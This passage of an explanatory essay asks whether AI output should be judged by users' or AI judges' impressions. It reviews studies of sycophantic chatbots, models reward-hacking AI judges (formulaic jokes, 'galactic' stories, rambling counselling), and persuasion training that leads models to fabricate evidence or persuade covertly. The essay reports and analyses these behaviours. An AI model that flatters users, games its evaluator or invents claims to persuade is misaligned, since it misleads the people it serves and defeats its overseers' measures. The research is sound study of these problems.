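Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were more inclined to use it again. Most of these measures concern intentions. The closest measure of behaviour was the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

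The effects on belief and willingness to make amends didn't depend on whether the reply was warm or neutral, or on whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. This counts against treating sycophancy as just excessive friendliness, since a chatbot can be pleasant to talk to and still tell users they were wrong.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. The Reddit verdicts may also reflect the norms of one online community, although the researchers got similar results using crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline.

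In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people's high ratings went with worse judgement by the standard of outside observers, which is a problem for treating satisfaction as success. But participants gave ratings only once, and nothing in the results suggests that those who were flattered would have changed their minds later. Flattery had made them surer that they were right, and many called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest.

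The shopper who bought the wrong television finds out by using it, but someone who was told they were right to ignore a friend may never find out whether that advice was wrong, especially if they then don't apologise and the friendship lapses. In such cases, it isn't enough to wait and ask people to rate the advice again. A better test would first show them the friend's side of the story, or what uninvolved readers thought.

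### What developers say satisfaction should mean

OpenAI addresses this question in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to satisfaction, which says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. The passage also warns that a model that privately decides what somebody really wants undermines their agency and risks paternalism.

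To avoid these dangers, the Spec has the model consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can say so. It should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

This is close to the view that success is an informed impression, except that the actual user decides what to do. The model may guess what the user would think if better informed, but only to decide what to mention. For example, it may warn the user about the email but may not quietly fail to send it.

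According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely. So the user's present taste matters more for how a conversation feels, while for choices with consequences the model should also consider whether the user will later regret them. This resembles the division between the experience part and the factual part of a goal. The two can be hard to separate, as when a user's preferred style is constant praise.

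Anthropic's constitution describes the behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec, and thinks the October update widened the difference. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI played down kindness and love of humanity, which aren't matters of style, when it cut what it called style guidance. A rule that tells a model to mention overlooked consequences can't list every occasion when a frightened person would rather have comfort first. OpenAI also relies on something like character for those cases. The Spec includes the value of care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

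A stated policy is weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Whether it is paternalistic to discount a user's rating

Cheng and colleagues' participants were adults discussing their own lives, and they preferred the flattering advice. A developer who trains a chatbot to flatter them less is overruling them on the basis of a Reddit vote. Some may have known they had behaved badly and briefly wanted someone to take their side.

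OpenAI has used a version of this argument about its own role. In a March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, it wrote that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. OpenAI has good reason to be wary of that because it has hundreds of millions of users.

But the later ratings also come from the users. In the study with 200 shoppers, the same people who gave the dishonest chatbot 3.74 gave it 2.65 after learning what they had bought. A developer who trains on the later ratings is still deferring to users, but when they know more. Training on the earlier ratings is also the developer's choice, since the developer decided when to ask.

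This reply is convincing for the television, but it has limits. Liang and colleagues carried out hindsight training with a language model that played the users and supplied their later judgments, so no real people gave later ratings. A developer who relies on this method is acting on a prediction of what people would say. Under the Model Spec, the model should not mistake such a prediction for their decision. Checking the predictions against ratings from actual customers would reduce this worry, but it would bring back the delay that simulation was meant to avoid.

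A later rating also deserves no extra weight when the person has learned nothing in between. Someone may laugh all evening at a comedian and decide the next morning that the jokes were poor. If the comedian misled nobody and the listener was sober, it's hard to see why the later judgment should count for more.

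## Does pleasing the judge please the audience? Evidence from writing, jokes and design

When a listener laughs all evening and finds the jokes poor the next morning, the same person makes both judgments, but in training the judge is often not part of the audience. Even if success is simply a good impression, we still have to say whose impression counts. We can test whether the choice of judge matters by training a model against one judge and then showing its work to others.

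### The funniest joke according to GPT-4.1

In an informal 2025 experiment, experimenters looked for the joke that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would rate funniest. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote several jokes at a time, GPT-4.1 scored them, and training made Qwen3-8B more likely to produce the jokes that scored above their group's average.

The first scoring prompt asked only how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5. Qwen soon did little but repeat classic jokes. The experimenters then wrote a longer scoring guide that also gave points for originality, and Qwen switched to absurdities. It often added a "bonus joke" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One joke ending with a tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

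A third prompt asked only about funniness but told GPT-4.1 to take originality into account. This led to high-scoring jokes about people being swindled by the devil, including one about a timeshare in hell. The experimenters then retrained an earlier version of the model. The eventual winner starts with a cat and a laser pointer, and goes on to a talking cat, a sacking, some wizardry, portals to a "Realm of Snacks", a union for mice and an accidental LinkedIn message.

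Scores rose during training, but the experimenters didn't find the jokes funny. Readers of their post tried other judges. One asked Claude 3.7 about the winning joke and got a 6, with a muddled explanation of why it was funny. When the reader added that some of the jokes would be bad and that complete honesty was essential, Claude gave it a 3 and correctly called it disjointed. Another reader tried this and still got a 7. A third found no prompt that reliably brought scores from OpenAI's models below 7 or 8.

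The experiment had no proper audience, only the experimenters and some readers who knew a machine had written the jokes. It still shows how a model can satisfy each new version of a scoring prompt without getting closer to what the prompt's writer had in mind. If the job had been to win a contest judged by GPT-4.1, the cat joke would have succeeded, as the trick on Armstrong's government inspector did.

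The developer of another joke-writing model anticipated one such trick. According to the model's page, *jokegen2 1t rl*, the scoring rules forbid the model to signal laughter or explain the joke, because otherwise it learns to add something like "lmao" to everything. The added word works like a laugh track for the judge, which is another language model.

### Nonsense with literary words in it

Models newer than GPT-4.1 have had similar trouble with prose. In March 2026 Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, published tests of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere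 or technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate the results out of 10 for literary quality.

The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One of the most extreme versions, which included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", got a high rating. Adding nonsense to an argument could also change how the models evaluated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

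Heilig had published a similar experiment the previous August. Afterwards he noticed GPT labelling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspected that somebody at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If so, the fix would cover those phrases but not the model's underlying preferences. He also warned that AI companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work, so one model's odd preferences can be passed on to the next.

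AI judges look more discerning in a different kind of test. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) damaged five passages by well-known writers in specific ways and had DeepSeek R1 score each version out of 10. Simplifying the sentence structure lowered the score by 2.8 points on average, and making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered it by only 0.4, although the model's explanations of its ratings had included praise for vocabulary. All the changes together lowered the score by 5.6 points.

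These results don't contradict Heilig's, even setting aside that the two researchers tested different models. Moëll started with good prose and made it worse, while Heilig started with dull prose and added features that often appear in good prose. A judge can notice the damage in the first case and still be fooled by the additions in the second, and training rewards a model for finding whatever the judge accepts. Recognising famous texts may also have helped DeepSeek R1. In a related test, it named the author or the work in 6 out of 30 cases.

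Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in Heilig's research, agreed that such phrases can short-circuit a model's judgement, but told AFP it was not clear that humans are very different. *Is AI Writing Still Nonsense?* (2025) gives some support for this doubt. It describes a nonsensical AI-written paper that received several positive reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. One reviewer complained that the paper was nearly impossible to understand, and ICLR later rejected it for breaking the conference's rules. However, an academic reviewer may be reluctant to admit they can't follow a paper, while someone reading a story for pleasure can just stop.

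If people are impressed by the same nonsense as the judge, a model that writes it has pleased both. The model has then succeeded if success only requires a good impression. But if the impression must be informed, it matters whether those readers still admired the sentence after trying to say what it meant.

### Testing a model with a second judge

Researchers often can't ask the audience, so they use a second judge that wasn't used in training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's fall, they conclude that the model is exploiting the training judge.

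*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to short stories and counselling. For stories, the training judge was a reward model built from human preferences between stories, and the second judge was a benchmark in which another language model scores 96 stories on 22 criteria. For counselling, the training judge had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the second judge was a benchmark of conversations with simulated patients, also scored by a language model.

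In both tasks the benchmark score rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. By the end of training, the story-writing model wrote about one theme whatever the prompt, and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic". The counselling model's replies had become long and rambling, and about 60% of them began with "Okay". When one client said that he had met his wife after her dentist's appointment and they had eaten ice cream, the model asked what she had been like on "that first date".

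The researchers' remedy is to add penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent outputs with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to like, and describes one as a new penalty. A smaller model then checks every output for all the current penalties, and the reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

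A penalty lapses when none of the sampled outputs triggers it any more. The penalties for stories included pseudo-profound dialogue that goes in circles, sentimental epilogues, and villains or sceptics who are won over immediately. The results were:

| | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
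| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

The story benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and the counselling benchmark from 1 to 6. In both tasks, the version with the lower reward model score did better on the benchmark.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the counselling judge. They added about 15,000 comparisons in which the better reply avoided the known bad habits, and trained a new reward model on the enlarged set. The counsellor trained against it went wrong in the same way, though mostly through different habits. Training the counsellor on whole conversations instead of single replies didn't prevent the problem either.

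Many of these habits are harmless in any one reply. A client who hears "Okay" once won't mind, and a reader may enjoy a story about a galactic empire. They become faults only through repetition, which a judge who sees one story at a time can't notice. Hume's true judges, who have compared many works, would notice it quickly, and so would a regular user of the story writer. Somebody who wants one bedtime story might reasonably be satisfied.

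### Whether the second judge is any better

The test is valid only if the second judge agrees with the audience more than the first does. Otherwise, a falling benchmark score shows only that the two judges disagree.

A simple calculation, which isn't from any of these papers, shows what the test can and can't detect. Suppose the first judge's score for a story is the sum of how much the audience would enjoy it and how much it appeals to some quirk of the judge. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A story that scores 4 then gets, on average, 2 points from enjoyment and 2 from the quirk.

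If a second judge of the same kind scores the story, and its quirks are unrelated to the first judge's, its average score is 2, which matches the audience's opinion. If the two judges' quirks have a correlation of 0.8, the second judge's average score is 3.6, and the researchers will believe the story is much better than it is. If the quirks are identical, the second judge will also give the story a 4.

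Language models share some quirks, such as the bias towards text attributed to human authors that Haverals and Martin found across 13 models. The readers who asked several models about the cat joke ran into the same problem. Because a second AI judge may share the first one's quirks, it gives better evidence when it detects a decline than when it detects nothing.

In the story experiment, the second judge may not have been the better one. The reward model was trained on people's preferences, and the benchmark relied on GLM 5.2, which also wrote the penalties. The version with penalties may therefore have scored higher partly because it suited GLM 5.2's own preferences. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models score the same conversations, and the pattern held. GLM 5.2's role in writing the penalties can't explain why the models trained on the reward model alone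 got worse, since their training used no penalties. Counting how often "galactic" appears also requires no judge.

Still, a reward model learns only from people's choices between ordinary stories. Using it to train a writing model then produces stories unlike any of those, so its scores for them are unreliable.

AI judges generally follow human ratings only loosely. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, measured this with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. Two language models acting as judges scored between about 0.03 and 0.33 on five tasks, including product descriptions and travel plans. If there are no ties, 0.33 means the judge and people put about two thirds of the pairs in the same order, compared with half for guessing.

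The researchers then collected fewer than 100 human ratings for each task, generated many possible criteria, and used the ratings to choose and weight them. With one of the two models, this method did better than the plain AI judge on all five tasks. With the other, it did better on four, but its scores for travel plans didn't usefully predict people's ratings. A developer who can't have the audience judge everything can therefore often improve an AI judge by asking the audience to rate a few dozen examples.

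### When training on a learned judge does please people

In some experiments, people have preferred the work of a model trained against an artificial judge. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge pictures that an AI generates from written descriptions. Annotators had scored pictures on how well they matched the description, realism, beauty and physical plausibility, with 15 to 20 example pictures for each possible score on each criterion. When choosing the better of two pictures, the reward model agreed with people 88.6% of the time.

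The researchers then trained a picture generator to score well with this reward model. Professional annotators compared its pictures with those of the original generator for 400 new descriptions, without knowing which generator had made which picture. The trained generator's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 41.3 percentage points. If a fifth of the comparisons had been ties, for example, it would have won about 61% and lost about 19%.

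Stories can benefit too, even with a much less accurate judge. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing the better of two story continuations. It agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model that outputs only a number.

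Human evaluators then compared stories for 300 new prompts:

| The trained story writer compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before this training | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A version trained on the conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The last row is hard to interpret because the story writer was also trained on a vast amount of extra fiction. The second row suggests that a better judge leads to better stories, though the two versions also differed in how they were trained. When Li and colleagues changed only the judge, evaluators still preferred the version trained with the better judge 62.7% of the time.

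So a judge that is wrong about nearly a third of pairs can still be worth training on. Its errors do little harm if they are varied enough to largely cancel out, but more if they all favour the same thing, because the model will learn to produce it.

These successes are consistent with the counselling and story experiments of Baldo and colleagues, in which the benchmark score also improved for a while. Jin and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, compared finished models with their starting points, which can't show whether further training would have made the models worse. Both teams also used judges trained on specialists' comparisons of the same kind, whereas GPT-4.1 had no special training for the joke contest. Two of the four things that the picture annotators scored, matching the description and physical plausibility, are mostly factual, so the result is weaker evidence about beauty than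 the headline figure suggests.

Training on preferences can damage pictures. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that it can push a generator outside the range of pictures it originally learned to make. A common method trains the generator to reproduce preferred pictures more accurately and rejected ones less accurately. Training on the rejected pictures moves the generator away from them without giving it a target, so it may end up making things that don't look like real pictures at all.

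How easy this is to see depends on what the judge rewards. If it rewards only legible lettering, a picture can have perfect lettering and an obviously ruined background. If it rewards how good the whole picture looks, Han and colleagues think the generator can still drift, but people are less likely to notice because the results look fine. That may not be a problem for any one picture, but a designer who relies on the generator for a wide range of styles may want some that it no longer produces.

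### Expert and lay readers

Screenwriters and clinical psychologists are convenient judges because they know their fields, but films are mostly for the general public and counselling is for clients. It therefore matters whether experts and the public like the same things.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared expert and lay readers' preferences in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Writers with graduate training and several AI models imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers compared the passages without knowing which were AI-written. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while the lay readers were divided. When the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages.

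The first result shows that the choice of judge can decide the winner. The second shows that experts' dislike of AI prose can change and doesn't have to come from knowing that a machine wrote it.

*The Reader Is the Metric* (2025), by Guillermo Marco, Julio Gonzalo and Víctor Fresno, gives a reason for such disagreements. They analysed the preferences of 101 critics, students and lay readers and found two broad groups. One, mainly non-experts, paid most attention to how readable and rich the text was on the surface. The other, mainly experts, cared more about how themes developed and how varied the rhetoric was. A reward model that averages the two groups' preferences may not match those of either group.

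Experts also disagree with each other. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues hired professional copy-editors to identify "slop", the popular name for poor, generic writing that seems to come from an AI. Three of the editors read the same 45 news articles and 10 answers to questions. Each judged whether a text was slop overall, then marked the passages that had problems.

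The copy-editors agreed on the overall verdict hardly more often than chance would predict. They agreed far more about where the problems were. For each pair of editors, 64% to 80% of the passages marked in the news articles overlapped. They seem to have seen the same faults but differed over how much those faults mattered. A developer can therefore learn more by asking experts to point out weaknesses than by asking for a single grade, which also hides the experts' reasons, and a lay audience might not share those.

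Experts are still not the right judges for every task. An expert who says that a thriller's dialogue is padded may be pointing out something that other readers would also dislike once they noticed it. But if the expert is tired of a plot that most readers have never met, the complaint reflects a difference in experience, and a publisher of holiday reading has good reason to ignore it. The simplest way to tell these two kinds of criticism apart is to show the expert's comments to ordinary readers and see whether the readers change their minds.

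### Attractive screens and tidy answers

In design, the audience's impression of one quality can affect its judgement of another. In 1995 Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura showed people different layouts for a cash machine's screen. How easy a layout looked to use correlated more strongly with how beautiful people found it than with the features meant to make it easy to use.

In *What Is Beautiful Is Usable* (2000), Noam Tractinsky, Adi Katz and Dror Ikar tested whether a cash machine's looks still affect how usable people think it is once they have used it. Their simulated machine was either attractive or less attractive, and either worked well or didn't. Even after using it, people rated the attractive versions as more usable, and how well the machine worked made no such difference to their ratings.

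Later research limits this finding. In *Is Beautiful Really Usable?* (2012), Alexandre Tuch and colleagues had 80 people search for items in one of four versions of an online shop. The shop's looks did not affect how usable people thought it was, but those who had struggled with a badly organised version found it uglier afterwards. The result probably differs from the earlier one because the researchers made the bad version very frustrating, and an attractive design seems to hide small annoyances better than large ones.

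A beautiful screen counts twice, as the doctor's warm manner does, and an AI trained on people's choices between two screenshots would be rewarded for both effects. Timing people on a task and counting how many fail would measure the factual part, usability, separately. Their opinion of the screen's looks could then be weighted by how much looks matter in that product, which is a lot for a game and very little for a defibrillator.

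On the website LM Arena, users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site ranks chatbots by these votes, but long answers with headings, lists and bold type may win votes regardless of their content. In 2024 the site's researchers introduced *style control*, which estimates this effect and removes it from the ranking.

The ordinary ranking gives every model a strength and calculates the chance that one model beats another from the difference between their strengths. Style control adds the difference in style between the two answers:

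chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × d)).

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and g is how strongly that difference affects votes. In practice there is a separate d and g for length, headings, lists and bold type. A computer finds the values of a, b and g that best fit all the votes. It can separate strength from style because the same model gives answers of different lengths to different questions.

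In an invented example, model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to a total of about 0.41 inside the bracket. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the difference in strength accounts for the remaining 0.11. If both models' answers had the same length and formatting, A's expected win rate would be about 53%.

In the researchers' first analysis, length had about eight times as large an effect as any kind of formatting. When they accounted for style, some small models, including GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

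The researchers acknowledged that length may go together with quality in ways their calculation can't separate. An answer may be longer because it covers an exception that the shorter one missed, and style control could then take away credit the model deserved. Similarly, a list may be the best way to present a recipe. The same vote can come from a user who wants something easy to scan, for whom the formatting is part of what makes the answer good, or from a user who was misled into taking the formatting as a sign of accuracy.

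## Can persuasion be scored without rewarding deception?

If neat formatting makes a chatbot's answer seem more accurate to voters than it is, it distorts their votes. But the task in persuasion is to change what people believe, so an evaluator can't simply treat that change as a distortion and remove it from the score.

Suppose a building firm hires an AI agent to win local support for a new housing estate. The agent tells residents, falsely, that the plans include a doctor's surgery, and their average support rises from 40 to 60 out of 100. Three parties could judge the result differently:

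- The *client* wants the change. Here the client is the building firm.
- The *listener* is the person whose belief changes, in this case a resident.
- The *evaluator* scores the attempt. This might be a polling company whose figures set the agent's reward.

The agent has fully succeeded for the client while misleading the residents. The poll measures support correctly, so if the return in Lang and colleagues' model is the client's, the overestimation error is zero and the agent has inflated nothing. But the residents wanted to know what the firm was going to build. If the return is instead the conversation's value to them, they will overestimate it for as long as they believe the firm will build the surgery.

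The evaluator can also misjudge the client's result, for example by polling residents on whether they agree with a statement when the firm needs them to sign a petition. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to change the attitudes and actions of 14,779 people, including whether they signed real petitions and gave money to charity. The models influenced both attitudes and actions, but the researchers found no evidence that the two effects were correlated.

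### Why persuasive chatbots become less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. It involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

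One of the two main ways they tried to make the models more persuasive was post-training, which adjusts a model after its initial training on text. In the most successful version, a reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's belief. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9. Across the study, post-training increased persuasion by up to 51%.

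The other way was to change the prompt. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

The persuasive models made more checkable claims per conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers had an AI with web search check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% accurate. But the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

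This doesn't show that falsehoods persuade people better than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts. That is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims, perhaps because a model asked for more facts runs out of good ones.

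Even so, an agent rewarded for changing beliefs gains nothing by checking whether its claims are true if false ones persuade just as well.

### Debating champions and covert persuasion

Newer experiments also suggest that persuasion depends on the amount of information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly a debater's message length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received coaching. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

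The AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by 21p.

Asking listeners whether the persuader was honest probably would not solve the scoring problem. In these experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

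All these people had agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot slips arguments into everyday use. They gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot throughout and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

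Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the arguments, because the subject seldom came up. Those who did still moved far less than people in the open conversation, which contained much more argument.

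Persuasion can still partly work when people know its aim, as openly labelled placebos can, though disclosure can weaken it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a 2026 experiment that found a drop of about 6.7 points on a 100-point scale when users learned that a chatbot intended to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a general warning beforehand reduced changes in attitudes and beliefs by about 46%.

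### Persuading with accurate claims only

Developers can also ask how persuasive a model remains when it has to tell the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth.

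In the first three experiments the model was GPT-4o. The researchers measured belief from 0 to 100:

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

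The instruction to be accurate reduced the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds but hardly changed its power to argue against them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it once it started presenting facts. But the instruction also made the model less persuasive when it did argue for the theory.

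In a fourth experiment, newer models were free to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of their supporting claims were false. So a capable model can stay truthful even when its instructions allow it to lie, but developers can't assume it will.

Honest persuasion can work well when the facts support it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested which parts of a conversation reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot that argued from evidence reduced belief by 10.9 points, and one told to inform people without trying to persuade them reduced it by 11.6. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change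 their minds made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a drop of several points.

### Three scores for the same two speeches

An evaluator could score persuasion in at least three ways: only by how much the listener's beliefs change, by that change with a penalty for false claims, or by how much of the change remains after the listener hears the other side.

An invented example shows how far these scores can differ. A council is deciding whether to build a tram line, and residents' average support is 40 out of 100. Two speakers address similar groups of residents:

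- The *exaggerated speech* makes a sound case about traffic and journey times. It also says that trade rose by 30% in a nearby town after a tram opened, when the true figure was 10%.
- The *selective speech* contains only true statements. It stresses that the government will pay to build the line, but leaves out that every household will have to pay £300 a year to run it.

Each speech raises support to 60. An opponent then corrects the trade figure for the first group and tells the second group about the annual charge. Support falls to 52 in the first group and 42 in the second.

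| How the evaluator scores the speech | Exaggerated speech | Selective speech | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change alone | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| Belief change, minus 5 for each false claim | 15 | 20 | Selective |
| Belief change left after the opponent replies | 12 | 2 | Exaggerated |

The penalty favours the speech that misled people about what they cared about most. The residents would probably have preferred the exaggerated speech, but they would have had good reason to complain about it too.

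### Rewarding belief change alone

Scoring persuasion only by belief change is easy and often matches what the client wants, but a fabrication scores as well as a fact if it changes belief by the same amount.

Training a model to persuade can also make it fabricate more, as Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another language model played the juror, and the prosecutor earned reward for raising the juror's estimated probability of conviction. With a sceptical juror that started at 10%, one prosecutor raised the estimate by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also made up more when selling houses and giving nutrition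 advice, which were not part of their training.

In these trials, unlike in the experiments with people, fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Simulated jurors may be easier to persuade with invented evidence than people are. If so, training against simulated listeners could teach an agent to lie more than training against real listeners would.

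Still, some gains with simulated audiences carry over to people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained a Llama model on the choices of simulated shoppers, and real people then preferred its sales pitches to those of the original model 56% of the time. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, despite instructions to stay truthful. The increase was small, but training on the shoppers' choices did nothing to discourage misrepresentation.

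### Subtracting a penalty for false claims

Wei and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic a prosecutor used. This cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but the juror's change of belief improved by only about a quarter during training. The penalty worked better against pressure, such as threats, than against distortion.

One difficulty is that a model may not know when it is making something up. The prosecutor models got worse at recognising fabricated claims during training. After being taught to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, they still used about as many misleading and coercive tactics, so they also needed an incentive to stop using them.

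A rough calculation, which isn't from any of these papers, suggests how large the penalty has to be. If each extra claim adds 0.3 points of belief change, as in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a penalty of more than 0.3 points is enough to deter a claim that the agent knows is false. But if the agent thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being false, the penalty has to exceed 1 point to deter it. A much larger penalty would deter useful claims that are probably true, and the agent might make statements too vague to check instead.

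More seriously, a penalty on false claims cannot catch the selective speech, which misleads by omission. Jones and Bergen (2024) warn of this in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. Selective truth probably explains much of the 4.6-point rise in conspiracy belief that remained when GPT-4o had to be accurate. An evaluator could also penalise important omissions, but would then have to decide which facts were important, and political opponents often disagree about that.

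### Letting the other side reply

If a persuader is scored on how convinced the listener remains after the other side replies, the other side has a reason to look for what the persuader left out. This method resembles hindsight feedback, except that the listener learns the other side's arguments and may never learn the outcome.

The conspiracy experiments suggest that true and false persuasion can be told apart by whether their effects survive a reply. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, an AI argued people out of a theory, and their belief stayed lower after they too had a correcting conversation. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) offers preliminary support for the idea that refuting a lie is easier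 than telling one convincingly.

However, Costello and colleagues introduced these corrections by telling people that the AI might have used false information, and they instructed the second chatbot to correct falsehoods. A real opponent, by contrast, may be dishonest or better at arguing. Since listeners are poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, a skilful false reply could cancel the effect of an honest speech. The evaluator would need opponents of similar ability who are also held accountable for what they say.

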